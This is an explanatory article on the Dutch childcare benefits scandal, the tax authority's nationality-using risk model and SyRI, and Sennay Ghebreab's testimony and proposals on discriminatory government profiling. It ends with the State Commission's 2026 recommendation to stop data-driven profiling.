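# Sennay Ghebreab on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and discriminatory government algorithms

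## The benefits scandal, SyRI and Ghebreab's part in the debate

Sennay Ghebreab is professor of Socially Intelligent Artificial Systems at the University of Amsterdam and takes part in the Dutch debate over how government bodies use data to decide whom to check for fraud. Much of that debate stems from the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare benefits. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

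The disputed practice is profiling, which *Principes voor profilering* (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, 2026) defines as systematically collecting, analysing and categorising the characteristics of groups or individuals to find patterns in behaviour, traits or risks. The Staatscommissie, or State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, advises the Dutch government. It prefers the term "data-driven profiling", which covers any selecting and categorising of citizens by characteristics or behaviour derived from data. Risk profiling is a narrower practice in which officials select people for checks by general characteristics that they expect to predict violations, without a concrete suspicion against anyone.

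### How parents came to owe the money back

Childcare benefit helps working or studying parents pay for a registered childcare centre or childminder. Parents report the hours of care, the hourly price and their income, and the tax authority pays an advance on the year's expected costs. It sets the final amount after assessing their income tax, and parents repay any surplus. Applicants were responsible for correct data and complete records and bore the risk of any mistake, according to *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), a preliminary investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens).

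The tax authority paid the benefit as an advance and settled it later, often with corrections out of proportion to the error. The law required it to recover the full amount due, without reductions. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own contribution, was enough for the tax authority to take back everything it had paid. Bills could run to tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted this strict practice until 23 October 2019, when it read the law as allowing officials to weigh the consequences for parents.

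Debt collection made matters worse. Anyone with a benefit debt could repay it over 24 months, and those who could not manage that could ask for a plan based on their means, unless their file was labelled "intent or gross negligence". Officials were supposed to prove intent or negligence, but between 2012 and 2019 they also applied the label automatically to debts above certain amounts (Amnesty gives €3,000). About 25,000 to 35,000 debtors received it. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens notes that a later sample suggested the label was wrong in about 94 percent of cases.

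The tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself. Amnesty International argues that this gave it a reason to seize money whether or not the accusations were correct.

### The risk classification model

From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm, the risk classification model, to find childcare benefit applications likely to contain an error. Its developers compared past applications that officials had judged correct with those they had judged incorrect. The model then scored new applications, and changes to existing ones, on several dozen indicators, including the number of children. An application scored higher the more it resembled earlier incorrect ones.

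Each month a staff member manually reviewed the 100 applications with the highest scores, according to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Dutch data protection authority's (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) decision to fine the finance minister. Low-scoring applications went through automatically. Amnesty International reports that the reviewer did not learn why the model had given a high score, and that payments stopped as soon as the model selected a parent. The reviewer could ask for more evidence and could label the application fraudulent.

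The model selected whom to examine, and people decided what happened next. The tax authority described this as supervision for inaccuracies and avoided the word fraud. Amnesty replied that the authority's own 2016 policy documents described supervision as a way to catch errors and abuse early, which made the model an anti-fraud tool in practice. Amnesty also called the model only a "small but important" part of the scandal. Many parents were investigated in other ways.

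### Where nationality came in

The data protection authority reported its findings on 16 July 2020 and imposed fines totalling €2.75 million on 25 November 2021. It distinguished between an indicator in the model, a store of old data and a set of fraud investigations. These affected different people, although accounts of the scandal easily conflate them.

The indicator recorded whether an applicant was Dutch or not. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens established that it was used from at least March 2016 until October 2018. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. Being non-Dutch could raise the score in combination with other indicators. The tax authority had a legitimate reason to look at nationality, since foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But an indicator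 that records only whether someone is Dutch does not show whether a foreigner meets that condition. The regulator pointed to a less intrusive indicator that would also have counted EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality and other foreigners with a valid residence permit. Because this alternative existed, the regulator found no objective justification for the distinction and ruled it discriminatory. The fine for this part was €1 million.

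In September 2020, the government conceded to the regulator that non-Dutch applicants had been more likely to face manual review and that this should never have happened. That is hard to reconcile with its August 2021 response to Amnesty, in which it still maintained that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor.

The stored data concerned Dutch citizens with a second nationality. The national population register stopped recording second nationalities for this group on 6 January 2014, but the benefits system kept the old entries until 30 June 2020. In May 2018 it held records on 1.4 million people with dual nationality, not all of whom were Dutch or had applied for childcare benefit. Dutch nationality alone satisfies the nationality condition for the benefit, so the tax authority did not need to know a Dutch citizen's second nationality. The data protection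 regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the minister €750,000 for storing the data unlawfully, but did not rule that the storage itself was discriminatory. The regulator had advised against keeping such data as early as 2012. In July 2017 the head of the tax authority told the regulator that the benefits office held no data on dual nationality, and the office corrected this only in April 2019.

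The fraud investigations made the most extensive use of nationality. From July 2013 staff drew up monthly counts of applications by nationality without any specific suspicion. When they received a fraud signal, they looked up the nationalities of the people involved because they thought a homogeneous group might point to organised abuse. They ran 213 such searches between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019 alone. Twice in 2014 they requested data on every benefit applicant of one nationality within a set period. Those searches found 6,074 Ghanaian and 363 Bulgarian applicants for childcare benefit. According to Amnesty International, the signal behind the Ghanaian search had concerned 120 to 150 people. The searches also included Dutch citizens with a second nationality. The regulator found no evidence in the results that nationality helped to detect fraud. It ruled these practices discriminatory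 too and fined the minister another €1 million.

The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible for benefits, had already endorsed the regulator's conclusions and reminded parliament of this in December 2021.

### "High benefit, high risk"

The tax authority also automatically selected large awards for a closer check, under the rule of thumb "high benefit, high risk" (*hoge toeslag, hoog risico*). This method needed no data on nationality and no learning algorithm.

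Large awards went disproportionately to poorer people because the benefit falls as income rises. Amnesty puts the reimbursement at up to 96 percent of childcare costs for low-income households and 33.3 percent for high-income ones. If two families each had an annual childcare bill of €15,000, the poorer one could receive €14,400 and the richer one about €5,000, so the rule would flag the poorer family first. If the tax authority then reclaimed everything, the poorer family would also owe almost three times as much.

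Dutch equal-treatment law has terms for the difference between this rule and the model's nationality indicator. Direct discrimination is unjustified unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic itself, such as race or nationality. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion particularly disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it. An indirect distinction is lawful if it is objectively justified, meaning that it pursues a legitimate aim by suitable, necessary and proportionate means. In data analysis, a proxy is a variable, such as postcode or language skill, that carries information about a protected characteristic. A model can treat groups differently through proxies even after its developers have removed nationality as an input.

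### What the Institute for Human Rights measured

After the data protection authority had examined what the tax authority did with nationality data, the Institute for Human Rights examined which people were checked. In a report of 15 September 2022, it analysed the records of everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 (527,838 people) and in 2018 (664,036). It counted people as being of foreign descent if they had a foreign nationality, alone or alongside a Dutch one, or had immigrated since 1989, and everyone else as being of Dutch descent. The table gives the share of each group that the tax authority selected at least once.

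| Form of check | Dutch descent, 2014 | Foreign descent, 2014 | Dutch descent, 2018 | Foreign descent, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 0.16% | 0.91% |
| "High benefit, high risk" | 0.48% | 2.63% | 0.61% | 2.13% |
| Organised-fraud investigations (CAF) | 0.07% | 1.05% | – | – |
| Checks before the final award | 10.37% | 16.56% | 17.82% | 21.17% |
| All of these together | 11.03% | 21.38% | 18.33% | 23.02% |

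CAF was a programme aimed at childminding agencies and other intermediaries, and it was no longer used as a form of supervision in 2018. The Institute's headline figures, such as "8.39 times more often" for the model in 2014, are odds ratios, which are close to the ratio of the percentages when events are rare. For all checks together, they overstate that ratio. The published figure for 2014 is 2.19, while the ratio of the percentages is 1.9.

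The gap persisted at later stages. Of the 2014 recipients, 3.25 percent of those of foreign descent received the label "intent or gross negligence", compared with 0.48 percent of those of Dutch descent. The Institute had to search free-text notes for the label and warned of errors in both directions. People of foreign descent also appeared far more often in the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, a database in which the tax authority recorded both suspected and established fraud. The data protection authority imposed a separate fine of €3.7 million over that database in 2022.

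According to figures from the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the model selected 0.60 percent of recipients with dual nationality in 2018, against 0.20 percent of those without, even though it treated dual nationals as Dutch. The nationality indicator cannot explain that gap, so other variables must have produced much of it. The model also selected people on low incomes and single people relatively often, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in its 2021–2022 session, which may help explain the gap.

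The Institute found that the type of childcare, the applicant's sex and the number of children did not explain most of the differences. It did not request data on income, the obvious factor to check given the "high benefit, high risk" rule. Its figures therefore show that the burden fell unequally, but do not establish why.

In its summary, *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, the Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) concluded that the facts were enough to support a legal presumption of indirect discrimination. This shifts the burden of proof to the tax authority, which has to show in each individual complaint that it did not break the law, for instance by demonstrating an objective justification.

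The two regulators also differed on the ground of discrimination. The data protection authority found unequal treatment by nationality, not race. The Institute, which can hear complaints about social security only on the ground of race, held that distinguishing between people of Dutch and foreign descent counts as a distinction by race. It reasoned that an official who uses nationality to predict behaviour is no longer using it to mean citizenship.

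### The political consequences

The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in August 2017, and the scandal became widely known in 2018. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice" (*ongekend onrecht*). The cabinet resigned the following month. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. According to Amnesty International, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by June 2021 and 19,000 of them had received compensation, though nobody then knew the exact total. Statistics Netherlands later found that nearly half of the applicants the government had recognised as victims were born abroad. In May 2022 the state secretary acknowledged that the tax authority's conduct around its fraud database had involved forms of institutional racism.

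### SyRI

A second system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), shaped the same debate. It linked personal data from municipalities, the tax authority, benefit agencies and other public bodies to find possible welfare and tax fraud. The data included details of work, benefits, taxes, housing, education and debts. The government used SyRI to flag addresses for investigation in selected neighbourhoods of cities including Rotterdam, Eindhoven and Haarlem.

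On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped SyRI. The court held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the system was too opaque and hard to verify to justify such a serious intrusion. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so nobody outside government could have tested whether SyRI discriminated. The judges saw a risk that it would draw biased connections, for example from low income or an immigrant background, but they did not find that it had discriminated.

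### Ghebreab's work

Ghebreab came to these questions from computer science. He took a master's degree in information systems in 1996 and a doctorate in medical imaging in 2001, both at the University of Amsterdam, according to PublicSpaces' speaker profile, *Sennay Ghebreab*. The profile describes his subject as information processing in artificial, neural and social systems. After postdoctoral work at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, he returned to Amsterdam in 2005 and worked on the links between computer vision and human vision, according to RiseUpp's *A Pioneer in Socially Intelligent AI and Digital Inclusion*.

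In December 2020, the month the parliamentary committee published its report, Ghebreab launched the Civic AI Lab, which develops AI with and for citizens. Its partners are the University of Amsterdam, the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, the city of Amsterdam and the Ministry of the Interior. He testified before the Senate in February 2022.

He is also a member of the State Commission, which the government set up in 2022 partly because of the benefits scandal. The commission was asked to consider, among other things, whether public bodies should be forbidden to use ethnicity in fighting fraud. Ghebreab co-chaired the subcommittee responsible for its May 2026 report on profiling. His documented comments are about profiling in general, not SyRI in particular.

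## How Ghebreab explains the discrimination and what he proposed

Ghebreab gave his fullest early account of the scandal on 11 February 2022, to a Senate committee investigating why anti-discrimination law works less well in practice than on paper. He argued that algorithms reflect the institutions that build and use them, so correcting them has to start there. The transcript, Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar gesprek* (2022), also includes testimony from Jacqueline Nieuwstraten, a Rotterdam social security lawyer whose cases bear on several of his points.

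### From biased data to biased institutions

In earlier interviews he emphasised data more. In September 2019 he told the Dutch IT magazine Computable that people recognise a cow partly by the grassy colours around it, because cows usually stand in meadows. He said computers that learn from human labels pick up human shortcuts too, including prejudices. "What we put into the machine comes out again," he said. He recalled that in 2005 a revolving door with a camera at his university let his white companions through but did not respond to him. Ghebreab, who has dark skin, suspected that the makers had used only photographs of white people.

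At that point he saw government mainly as an inadequate regulator. He said it lacked the technical capacity and staff diversity to use or regulate AI fairly, and might be running discriminatory algorithms itself. According to a short news item in Computable, he proposed taking civil rights into account from the start, being critical of the labels people attach to data, and using inclusive development teams.

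A second, undated interview with Computable probably took place in the last weeks of 2020, since it mentions the opening of the Civic AI Lab on 10 December 2020 and Ghebreab dates the data protection authority's July 2020 findings to "earlier this year". He complained that people who work on AI concentrate on its technical promise and neglect its social consequences. One of his examples was a British algorithm for predicting exam results, which relied partly on location and so disadvantaged pupils from poorer areas. Another was the benefits scandal, which he called ethnic profiling by algorithm, attributing that conclusion to the data protection authority.

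The regulator found discrimination by nationality but could not establish whether the tax authority had processed data on ethnicity, according to Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021). Amnesty called the discrimination ethnic profiling, reasoning that nationality can be a component of ethnicity under human rights treaties. Ghebreab's description is closer to Amnesty's later reading than to the regulator's finding, which he cited.

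By 2022 his emphasis had shifted to institutions. He told the senators that the problem is often in the organisation and society in which people develop, apply and monitor algorithms, and less often in the technology. Governments have historically used AI for security, to catch fraudsters and criminals, and he thought this shaped everything that followed. He wanted governments to start by asking how they could help citizens. He also saw algorithms as an opportunity, because they make an institution's assumptions measurable and therefore easier to correct.

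This is hard to reconcile with a profile for Computable's 2021 awards, in which the magazine reported that he saw ways to make AI technology neutral at its base. If an algorithm reflects the institution around it, a neutral base would not keep it neutral for long. He later dropped this suggestion. In his inaugural lecture, *Infinity, Kaleidoscopy and Society*, Ghebreab (2023) said that the tax authority's system "merely reflected and implemented" the government's dominant assumptions about ethnic minorities and low-income families, and that people blame AI to avoid examining those assumptions.

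### An "explicit" case, with details he did not know

Ghebreab told the Senate committee that there was hardly a more explicit form of institutional discrimination than the benefits scandal. Institutional discrimination arises from an organisation's rules and routines, whatever the attitudes of its staff. He added that "we" did not know which data and algorithms the government had used.

Much was already public by then. Amnesty International had described the risk classification model, including its use of nationality, in October 2021. On 26 November, eleven weeks before the hearing, the government released internal documents about it. The documents accompanying Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021) included a 75-page data protection assessment and a March 2014 working description of risk selection. But Amnesty could not tell how many people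 the model had harmed, and parliament received an overview of the indicators only on 21 April 2022, in a letter published by the Tweede Kamer.

He also said the tax authority had looked at "a man of a certain age" and of a certain ethnic origin. The published findings do not describe such a profile, and many of Nieuwstraten's clients in these cases were single mothers.

His broader judgement has more support than these details, notably that fraud investigators routinely searched by nationality and that the state secretary later admitted forms of institutional racism. But *Gelijk recht doen* (Houtzager and Verbeek, 2022), a case study of social security for the same Senate inquiry, found little legal proof of algorithmic discrimination beyond the benefits scandal and concentrated on how it could occur.

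### The five dimensions

When asked how to prevent discrimination, Ghebreab named five dimensions that matter in building an algorithm. He described them in general terms, and the facts of the benefits case fit some better than others.

Ghebreab began with an algorithm's plan and purpose. He said organisations should state what it is for, usually to streamline a process or cut costs, and should also build equal treatment into its goals. The tax authority's model could have seemed successful at finding incorrect applications even while it sent a disproportionate number of foreigners to manual review.

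On people and perspectives, Ghebreab argued that teams with similar professional and personal backgrounds develop blind spots. Nieuwstraten gave an example from student grants. The agency that pays them used distance from the parental home to select students for checks on whether they really lived away from home. She said some families do not want a daughter to live alone in another city but accept her lodging with relatives. A team that knew such families might have recognised this as ordinary. It is harder to show that a more varied team would have helped in the benefits case, because the findings on the model do not establish who built it or what objections they considered.

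His third dimension was data, past and present. He said developers can use old data but must correct them and adapt them to the current situation and the local population. The tax authority's model learned from officials' earlier judgements, so if those judgements were uneven, its scores could be too. The benefits office also neglected to update its records of second nationalities.

Ghebreab next discussed processes and procedures, by which he meant accountability and transparency. Parents, like the reviewing officials, got no explanation. According to Amnesty International, their files contained nothing about how or why the system had selected them. Nieuwstraten had represented many of these parents before the affair had a name. She had wondered why almost all of them had a non-Dutch background, but she had never considered that an algorithm might be involved.

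Ghebreab contrasted this secrecy with the private sector, which he considered more open and more willing to admit mistakes. He gave no evidence for the comparison. In 2019 he had been much more sceptical about companies, telling Computable that their talk of fair and explainable AI could easily be lip service because their business models are built around customers rather than citizens with rights.

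The last dimension, representation and participation, was perhaps the most important to him. Citizens should take part in designing, developing and applying an algorithm, and he called them the "self-cleaning capacity" of the system. He had told the University of Amsterdam (2021) he was certain that more "co-creation" would have meant fewer problems like the benefits scandal. The case gives some reason to doubt this. Participation helps only if the organisation has to act on what citizens say, and the nationality indicator stayed in the model for more than a year after the National Ombudsman had criticised the tax authority's treatment of parents.

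### How selective checks appear to justify themselves

Past data can mislead even when every recorded violation is real. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 families, and 100 families in each group break the rules. An agency can check 400 families a year. Because it distrusts group B, it checks 300 randomly chosen families there and 100 in group A. It finds 30 violations in B and 10 in A.

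If the agency's records count every unchecked family as compliant, the violation rate appears to be 3 percent in B and 1 percent in A. The agency therefore moves 60 checks from A to B. The next year it finds 36 violations in B and 4 in A. Group B now looks nine times as risky, although both groups have behaved the same way throughout.

Dividing the violations by the number of checks reveals the mistake, because in both groups one check in ten finds a violation. This works only if officials judge both groups by the same standard. If they treat a missing signature as an oversight in group A but as a violation in group B, the labels are skewed and the division does not help.

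This loop follows from Ghebreab's warning about old data, though he did not describe it to the senators. Nieuwstraten came close to describing it when she said that officials who look only for fraud will find fraud. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) had already described a "discriminatory loop" in which the model's self-learning mechanism reproduced the flaws in its design.

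### More data and a "right to unequal treatment"

Ghebreab, a critic of government profiling, told the senators that reducing discrimination may require more and better data about people and communities, provided the government uses the data to improve those people's position. He accepted that many people fear their data will be used against them, and that this fear is often justified.

One of his own projects is an example of the supportive use he had in mind. The Dutch authorities place refugees mostly where there is room. He told the University of Amsterdam that an algorithm developed at Stanford can instead use the results of earlier placements to find where a particular person has the best chance of work or education. Such a system may use the kind of background information that would be alarming in a fraud model.

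Senator Hamit Karakus asked whether the law should allow data and algorithms only for supporting people and never for repression. Ghebreab answered that governments should be very careful about which data they use to detect fraud and could be freer with data that strengthen people's position. In 2022 he therefore wanted stricter limits on punitive use but did not ask for a ban. He also did not explain how to stop an agency that collects data to help people from later using them for enforcement. In its 2026 report, the State Commission made people's explicit consent a condition of supportive use.

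He also regarded privacy law as an obstacle. The committee's chair, Ruard Ganzevoort, said municipalities had reported that data protection rules made it difficult to check afterwards whether their decisions had indirectly discriminated by ethnicity. Ghebreab suggested that a watchdog could examine such effects in a protected environment. When Ganzevoort asked about an exception to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, Ghebreab replied only that he doubted whether the law would meet future needs. Seven months later the Institute for Human Rights published its comparison of checks on parents of Dutch and foreign descent. According to the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, the institute could do this because it has statutory investigative powers. This supports the idea of a watchdog and shows that some of this work was possible without changing the GDPR.

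Ghebreab predicted a shift from a right to equal treatment towards a "right to unequal treatment". He expected more groups to demand solutions that fit their needs as the population becomes more diverse and technology makes tailored services easier. He did not know how the law would accommodate this. Nieuwstraten agreed with the idea but found it hard to say what it would mean in practice. Dutch law already allows the government to take targeted measures for groups that demonstrably face structural disadvantage, if those measures are objectively justified.

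### The senators' objections

Senator Greet Prins asked about an earlier witness's statement that agencies now select people by their behaviour and keep the criteria secret so that nobody can game them. Ghebreab did not find this logical and said it revealed more about how these organisations view people. He may be right about that, but it does not answer the worry, because some people might well change what they enter on a form if they knew which entries led to a check. A better reply would have separated the criteria that applicants can easily change from those they can't. Few applicants can change their nationality or family composition to avoid a check, so keeping those indicators secret protects very little. The government stopped using the model in July 2020 (letter to the Tweede Kamer, 2021) and released its documents only afterwards, so the benefits case does not test the gaming argument.

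Prins then asked how anyone could recognise a mistake by a system that nobody can follow. Ghebreab answered that citizens would notice, and that the government should give them ways to report errors and see what happens to their reports. This works for a parent who receives an absurd bill, but much less well for discrimination, which shows up only when someone compares many cases. Nieuwstraten said that her clients rarely claimed to have suffered discrimination. She saw a pattern across their files but could not prove it, so she wanted the government to bear the burden of proof. The government likewise explained, in a letter of 8 December 2021 published by the Tweede Kamer, that the model's outcomes become visible only in a larger group of high-scoring applications. Officials had found certain kinds of people over-represented when they examined the 1,000 highest scores from one month of 2019.

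Prins then said that dishonest citizens would complain too, and asked how the government would know whom to believe. Ghebreab conceded that repressive systems might need other mechanisms that do not rely on citizens, but did not say what those would be. He also agreed that different purposes call for different systems. This leaves a large gap, because the tax authority's model was a tool for detecting errors and abuse, and for such tools he had just set aside the dimension he considered perhaps the most important.

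### Organisation or algorithm?

In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (2025), Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe of Delft University of Technology later examined how the tax authority's systems and staff interacted. They used a safety engineering method that traces accidents to how the parts of a system control and inform one another, and identified three mechanisms.

One failure was poor coordination between divisions, which entered and updated risk signals in a central database by their own standards. Caseworkers could not tell who had registered a signal, changed it or acted on it. Another was a misunderstanding about a tick box labelled "1x1", which meant that a case needed further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre took it as proof of fraud and denied people a personal payment plan. Neither failure required a learning algorithm, and both support Ghebreab's view that the organisation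 was at fault, as does the "high benefit, high risk" rule.

The remaining mechanism, which complicates that view, involved a monitoring list of people the tax authority suspected of fraud or gross negligence. They stayed on it for 4.8 years on average. Risk models flagged any signal about a listed person and passed it to a caseworker. Until 2019 the tax authority also used data from the list to train and test those models. People on the list therefore received more scrutiny, and officials were more likely to conclude, rightly or wrongly, that they had committed fraud.

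Ghebreab can still trace the fault to people in the organisation, because they chose to connect the list to the models. But this loop amplified bias as well as reflecting it. At the hearing, he called algorithms "at least" a reflection of society, which leaves room for amplification, but the phrase "merely reflected" in his 2023 lecture does not. Enbergs and colleagues show that the design of the algorithms mattered, but they do not estimate how much harm each mechanism caused or say whether the childcare benefit model was among those trained on the list.

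### The algorithm register

Karakus also asked about an algorithm register, a public list in which government bodies describe the algorithms they use. In June 2022 Houtzager and Verbeek noted that Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague already had one and suggested encouraging a national version. Ghebreab called a register a good first step but a "very passive" form of transparency. He said it would let citizens know which algorithms the government used, but that they also needed to know how an algorithm affected people and whether complaints led to changes.

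The national register has since fallen short of even that first step. According to the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, it held 1,392 algorithms on 26 March 2026, and government bodies had classed 38 of them (2.7 percent) as high-risk AI systems. Under the EU's AI Act, that category includes systems that affect access to public services and benefits. The data protection authority thinks agencies often fail to recognise such systems and are unsure of the definition.

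The low share does not prove this by itself, since many government algorithms are harmless. Much of what municipalities have registered is for routine work such as processing email or anonymising documents. The missing entries are stronger evidence. In March 2026 the data protection authority reported that many municipal organisations had registered no algorithms. Registration is voluntary and agencies classify their own systems, so a citizen who finds nothing in the register cannot conclude that a municipality does no profiling. The authority wants registration to become compulsory, which would help fill the gaps, but citizens would still not learn what an agency does with their complaints.

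## The 2026 call to stop government profiling

On 7 May 2026 the State Commission published its interim report "Principles for profiling" and urged the government to stop data-driven profiling. This went further than the limits Ghebreab had proposed to the Senate in 2022. He and Linnet Taylor, a professor at Tilburg University, chaired the subcommittee responsible for the report. The report gives the joint position of all eight commission members, so it does not show which arguments were his. Eight outside experts commented on a draft, including one from the tax authority and two from Amnesty International.

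### Parliament's two questions

Under its founding decree of May 2022, the commission had to consider whether banning government bodies from using ethnicity to fight fraud was possible and desirable. It also had to explore whether the government could allow risk profiles to distinguish by race and nationality only to protect or support people.

Both tasks came from motions in the lower house. The first motion, in April 2021, asked the government to keep its agencies from using ethnicity to fight fraud, according to the explanatory note in *Discriminatie doorbreken* (2026), the final report of the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme. The decree rephrased that request as a question.

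On the first question, the commission found that the law already leaves very little room. A profile may not distinguish directly by race, a legal term that covers ethnic origin. It may distinguish indirectly only with an objective justification, which courts must assess very strictly. An agency may use nationality where the legal status itself matters, as in the Schengen rules on travel without border checks. In other cases, nationality overlaps with ethnicity in practice and must pass the same test.

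A ban on using ethnicity would therefore largely repeat existing law. It also would not have covered the "high benefit, high risk" rule, which needed no ethnic data. The commission asked the broader question of whether data-driven profiling suits a government that wants to prevent discrimination.

### How mistakes became fraud

The commission's argument starts with the definition of fraud. When the government introduced a stricter law on social security fraud in 2013, the Council of State advised it to use the word only for deception that was presumably intentional. The cabinet instead equated fraud with any culpable failure to provide required information. People who had made honest mistakes could now face heavy fines as fraudsters.

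Nieuwstraten, the Rotterdam lawyer who testified alongside Ghebreab in 2022, described to the Eerste Kamer how this works in social assistance. Recipients have to report cash they withdraw in a gambling venue and money a neighbour pays them back for groceries, but many do not know this. If they fail to report it, they may have to repay benefits, and because the debt counts as a fraud debt, they cannot get a debt settlement.

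This affects profiling because a model learns from the labels it is given. If officials label both a swindle and an unreported grocery payment as fraud, the model will partly learn to find people who struggle with the rules. The commission adds that such a loosely defined term makes it hard to establish a profile's purpose. Nobody can judge whether a profile is necessary without a fixed purpose.

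Political pressure added to this. Early in 2013, benefit fraud by criminal organisations, which the press called the "Bulgarian fraud", caused an outcry. In May the junior finance minister announced nine measures, including withholding advance payments where the fraud risk was high and greater use of risk profiles by municipalities. A parliamentary inquiry later found that attitudes towards benefit recipients and people with a migration background had hardened. This history helps explain why agencies profiled more, but it is not an argument against profiling itself, since a government could return to the narrower meaning of fraud and still profile.

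### A choice about how to treat people

The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme calls profiling a normative choice, because the government decides to treat citizens differently without a concrete suspicion against them. Agencies often present it as a technical way to work efficiently. The commission wants an open political debate about the choice, but says debate tends to start after a scandal and to concern only that scandal. When the appeal court in The Hague ruled on ethnic profiling by the border police, the government concluded that the judgment applied to that case alone.

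The commission also gives the example of a law that lets the tax authority, the police, municipalities and other bodies combine and analyse data about citizens, for instance to estimate fraud risk. The data protection authority wanted judges to review this data sharing and profiling. Parliament passed the law without that safeguard, and the government bodies have to check for themselves whether their profiling is lawful.

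### The three tests

The commission then tested profiling against three principles of good government, which it took from an advisory council on public administration.

On the rule of law, it found that agencies repeatedly break privacy and equal-treatment law when they profile, and that citizens can do little about it. No single law regulates profiling, so agencies have to piece together rules from several fields and check their own compliance. The Dutch equal treatment act does not cover unilateral government acts, such as selecting someone for a check or imposing a fine, unless they involve a distinction by race in social security. That exception has allowed the Institute for Human Rights to handle dozens of cases from parents in the benefits scandal since 2023. In other fields, people who suspect discrimination have to go to the administrative court, and the cost deters many of them.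 In March 2026 the interior minister announced work on a bill to extend the act.

The commission's main finding on democracy was that the people most affected by profiling have little influence on it and often do not know it happens. In many cases the law allows the government to refuse them access to their data. The commission wants agencies to draw on citizens' experience as well as statistics. It compares one-sided data to the gaps in medical knowledge about women's bodies, which make women less likely to get suitable care for some conditions. In 2022, Ghebreab had made a similar case for participation.

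Administrative capacity means the ability to act effectively, efficiently and proportionately. Here the commission found too little evidence that profiling works. It also criticised agencies for paying more attention to the number of violations they find than to whether people follow the rules.

Many of these findings concern how Dutch agencies have behaved, and an agency could in principle fix secrecy, weak supervision and missing evaluations. Some of the problems would remain even if agencies chose people by lot, since anyone whose file an official misjudges needs legal protection. The three tests therefore make a better case for suspending profiling until agencies can meet the conditions than for banning it permanently. Unequal selection, however, comes from profiling itself.

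### Cumulative discrimination

Cumulative discrimination occurs when the same groups repeatedly face unequal treatment, in different parts of life or from different organisations. Feedback loops can cause it within one agency, but the commission is also concerned about the effects of many agencies profiling at once.

Suppose four agencies each check 5 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B every year, and choose whom to check independently of one another. The table shows the share of each group that is checked a given number of times in a year.

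| Checks in one year | Group A | Group B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| By any one agency | 5% | 10% | 2 times |
| Two or more in total | 1.4% | 5.2% | 3.7 times |
| Three or more in total | 0.05% | 0.37% | 7.7 times |

Each agency may decide that checking group B twice as often is proportionate, without seeing that members of the group are almost eight times as likely to face three or more checks. If the agencies use similar indicators or share data, they will select the same people even more often.

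Existing assessment methods miss this because each agency applies them to its own system. These methods include the Institute for Human Rights' framework for risk profiling and Utrecht University's human rights impact assessment for algorithms. The Institute's 2022 study of the benefits office did add up several forms of check, but all of them belonged to one organisation.

The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme has no figures on how many people face profiling by several agencies at once. Its evidence comes mainly from surveys of people's experiences of discrimination. Its final report repeats its 2025 finding that more than a third of Dutch people of Turkish or North African origin experience discrimination in more than one sector, such as housing and education. They also feel more economically vulnerable and trust institutions less. These findings make repeated profiling of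 the same groups a serious concern, but they do not measure how much government profiling contributes to these problems.

### What the commission recommended

The interim report contains five main recommendations:

- Government bodies should stop current and planned uses of profiling, and the government should limit its further spread.
- They should use alternatives such as random checks or checks of every case.
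- If the government still considers profiling necessary, it must show that it is necessary and proportionate before starting again, and must document this openly. It must also test that the profile has no direct or indirect discriminatory effects. These duties cover the decision to profile, the design of the tool and its use in practice.
- A central supervisor should carry out an independent assessment before an agency uses a profiling algorithm, and should also guard against cumulative discrimination across society.
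- The law should give public bodies a duty to promote equality and prevent discrimination.

The condition about discriminatory effects could refer only to effects without an objective justification, or to any difference between groups. The commission's own account of the law supports the first reading, which would ask agencies to prove that they obey the law. Under the second, hardly any profile could pass, since even income or family composition will usually select some groups more than others.

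The 2026 call acknowledges that stopping could be drastic for the agencies, but gives no estimate of the staff or money that random or full checks would require. Instead, it points out that compensating victims can cost billions of euros. That comparison is incomplete, because much of the harm in the benefits scandal came from strict recovery rules, and random selection alone would not have prevented it.

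### What changed in the final report

In its final report, published in June 2026, the commission repeated the call to stop but worded the detailed version more narrowly, telling government bodies to end current and planned data-driven profiling "for fraud policy". Elsewhere in the report, it still refers to public tasks and services in general, so it is unclear whether the call also covers profiling outside fraud policy.

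The final report is stricter in other respects. It recommends that the interior ministry make random sampling the norm across government, set conditions for exceptions and check that agencies abandon profiling. Carolus Grütters, a legal scholar, had proposed something similar to the commission in December 2025. He wanted administrative law to require random samples unless an agency could show that they were impossible and that its own selection did not discriminate.

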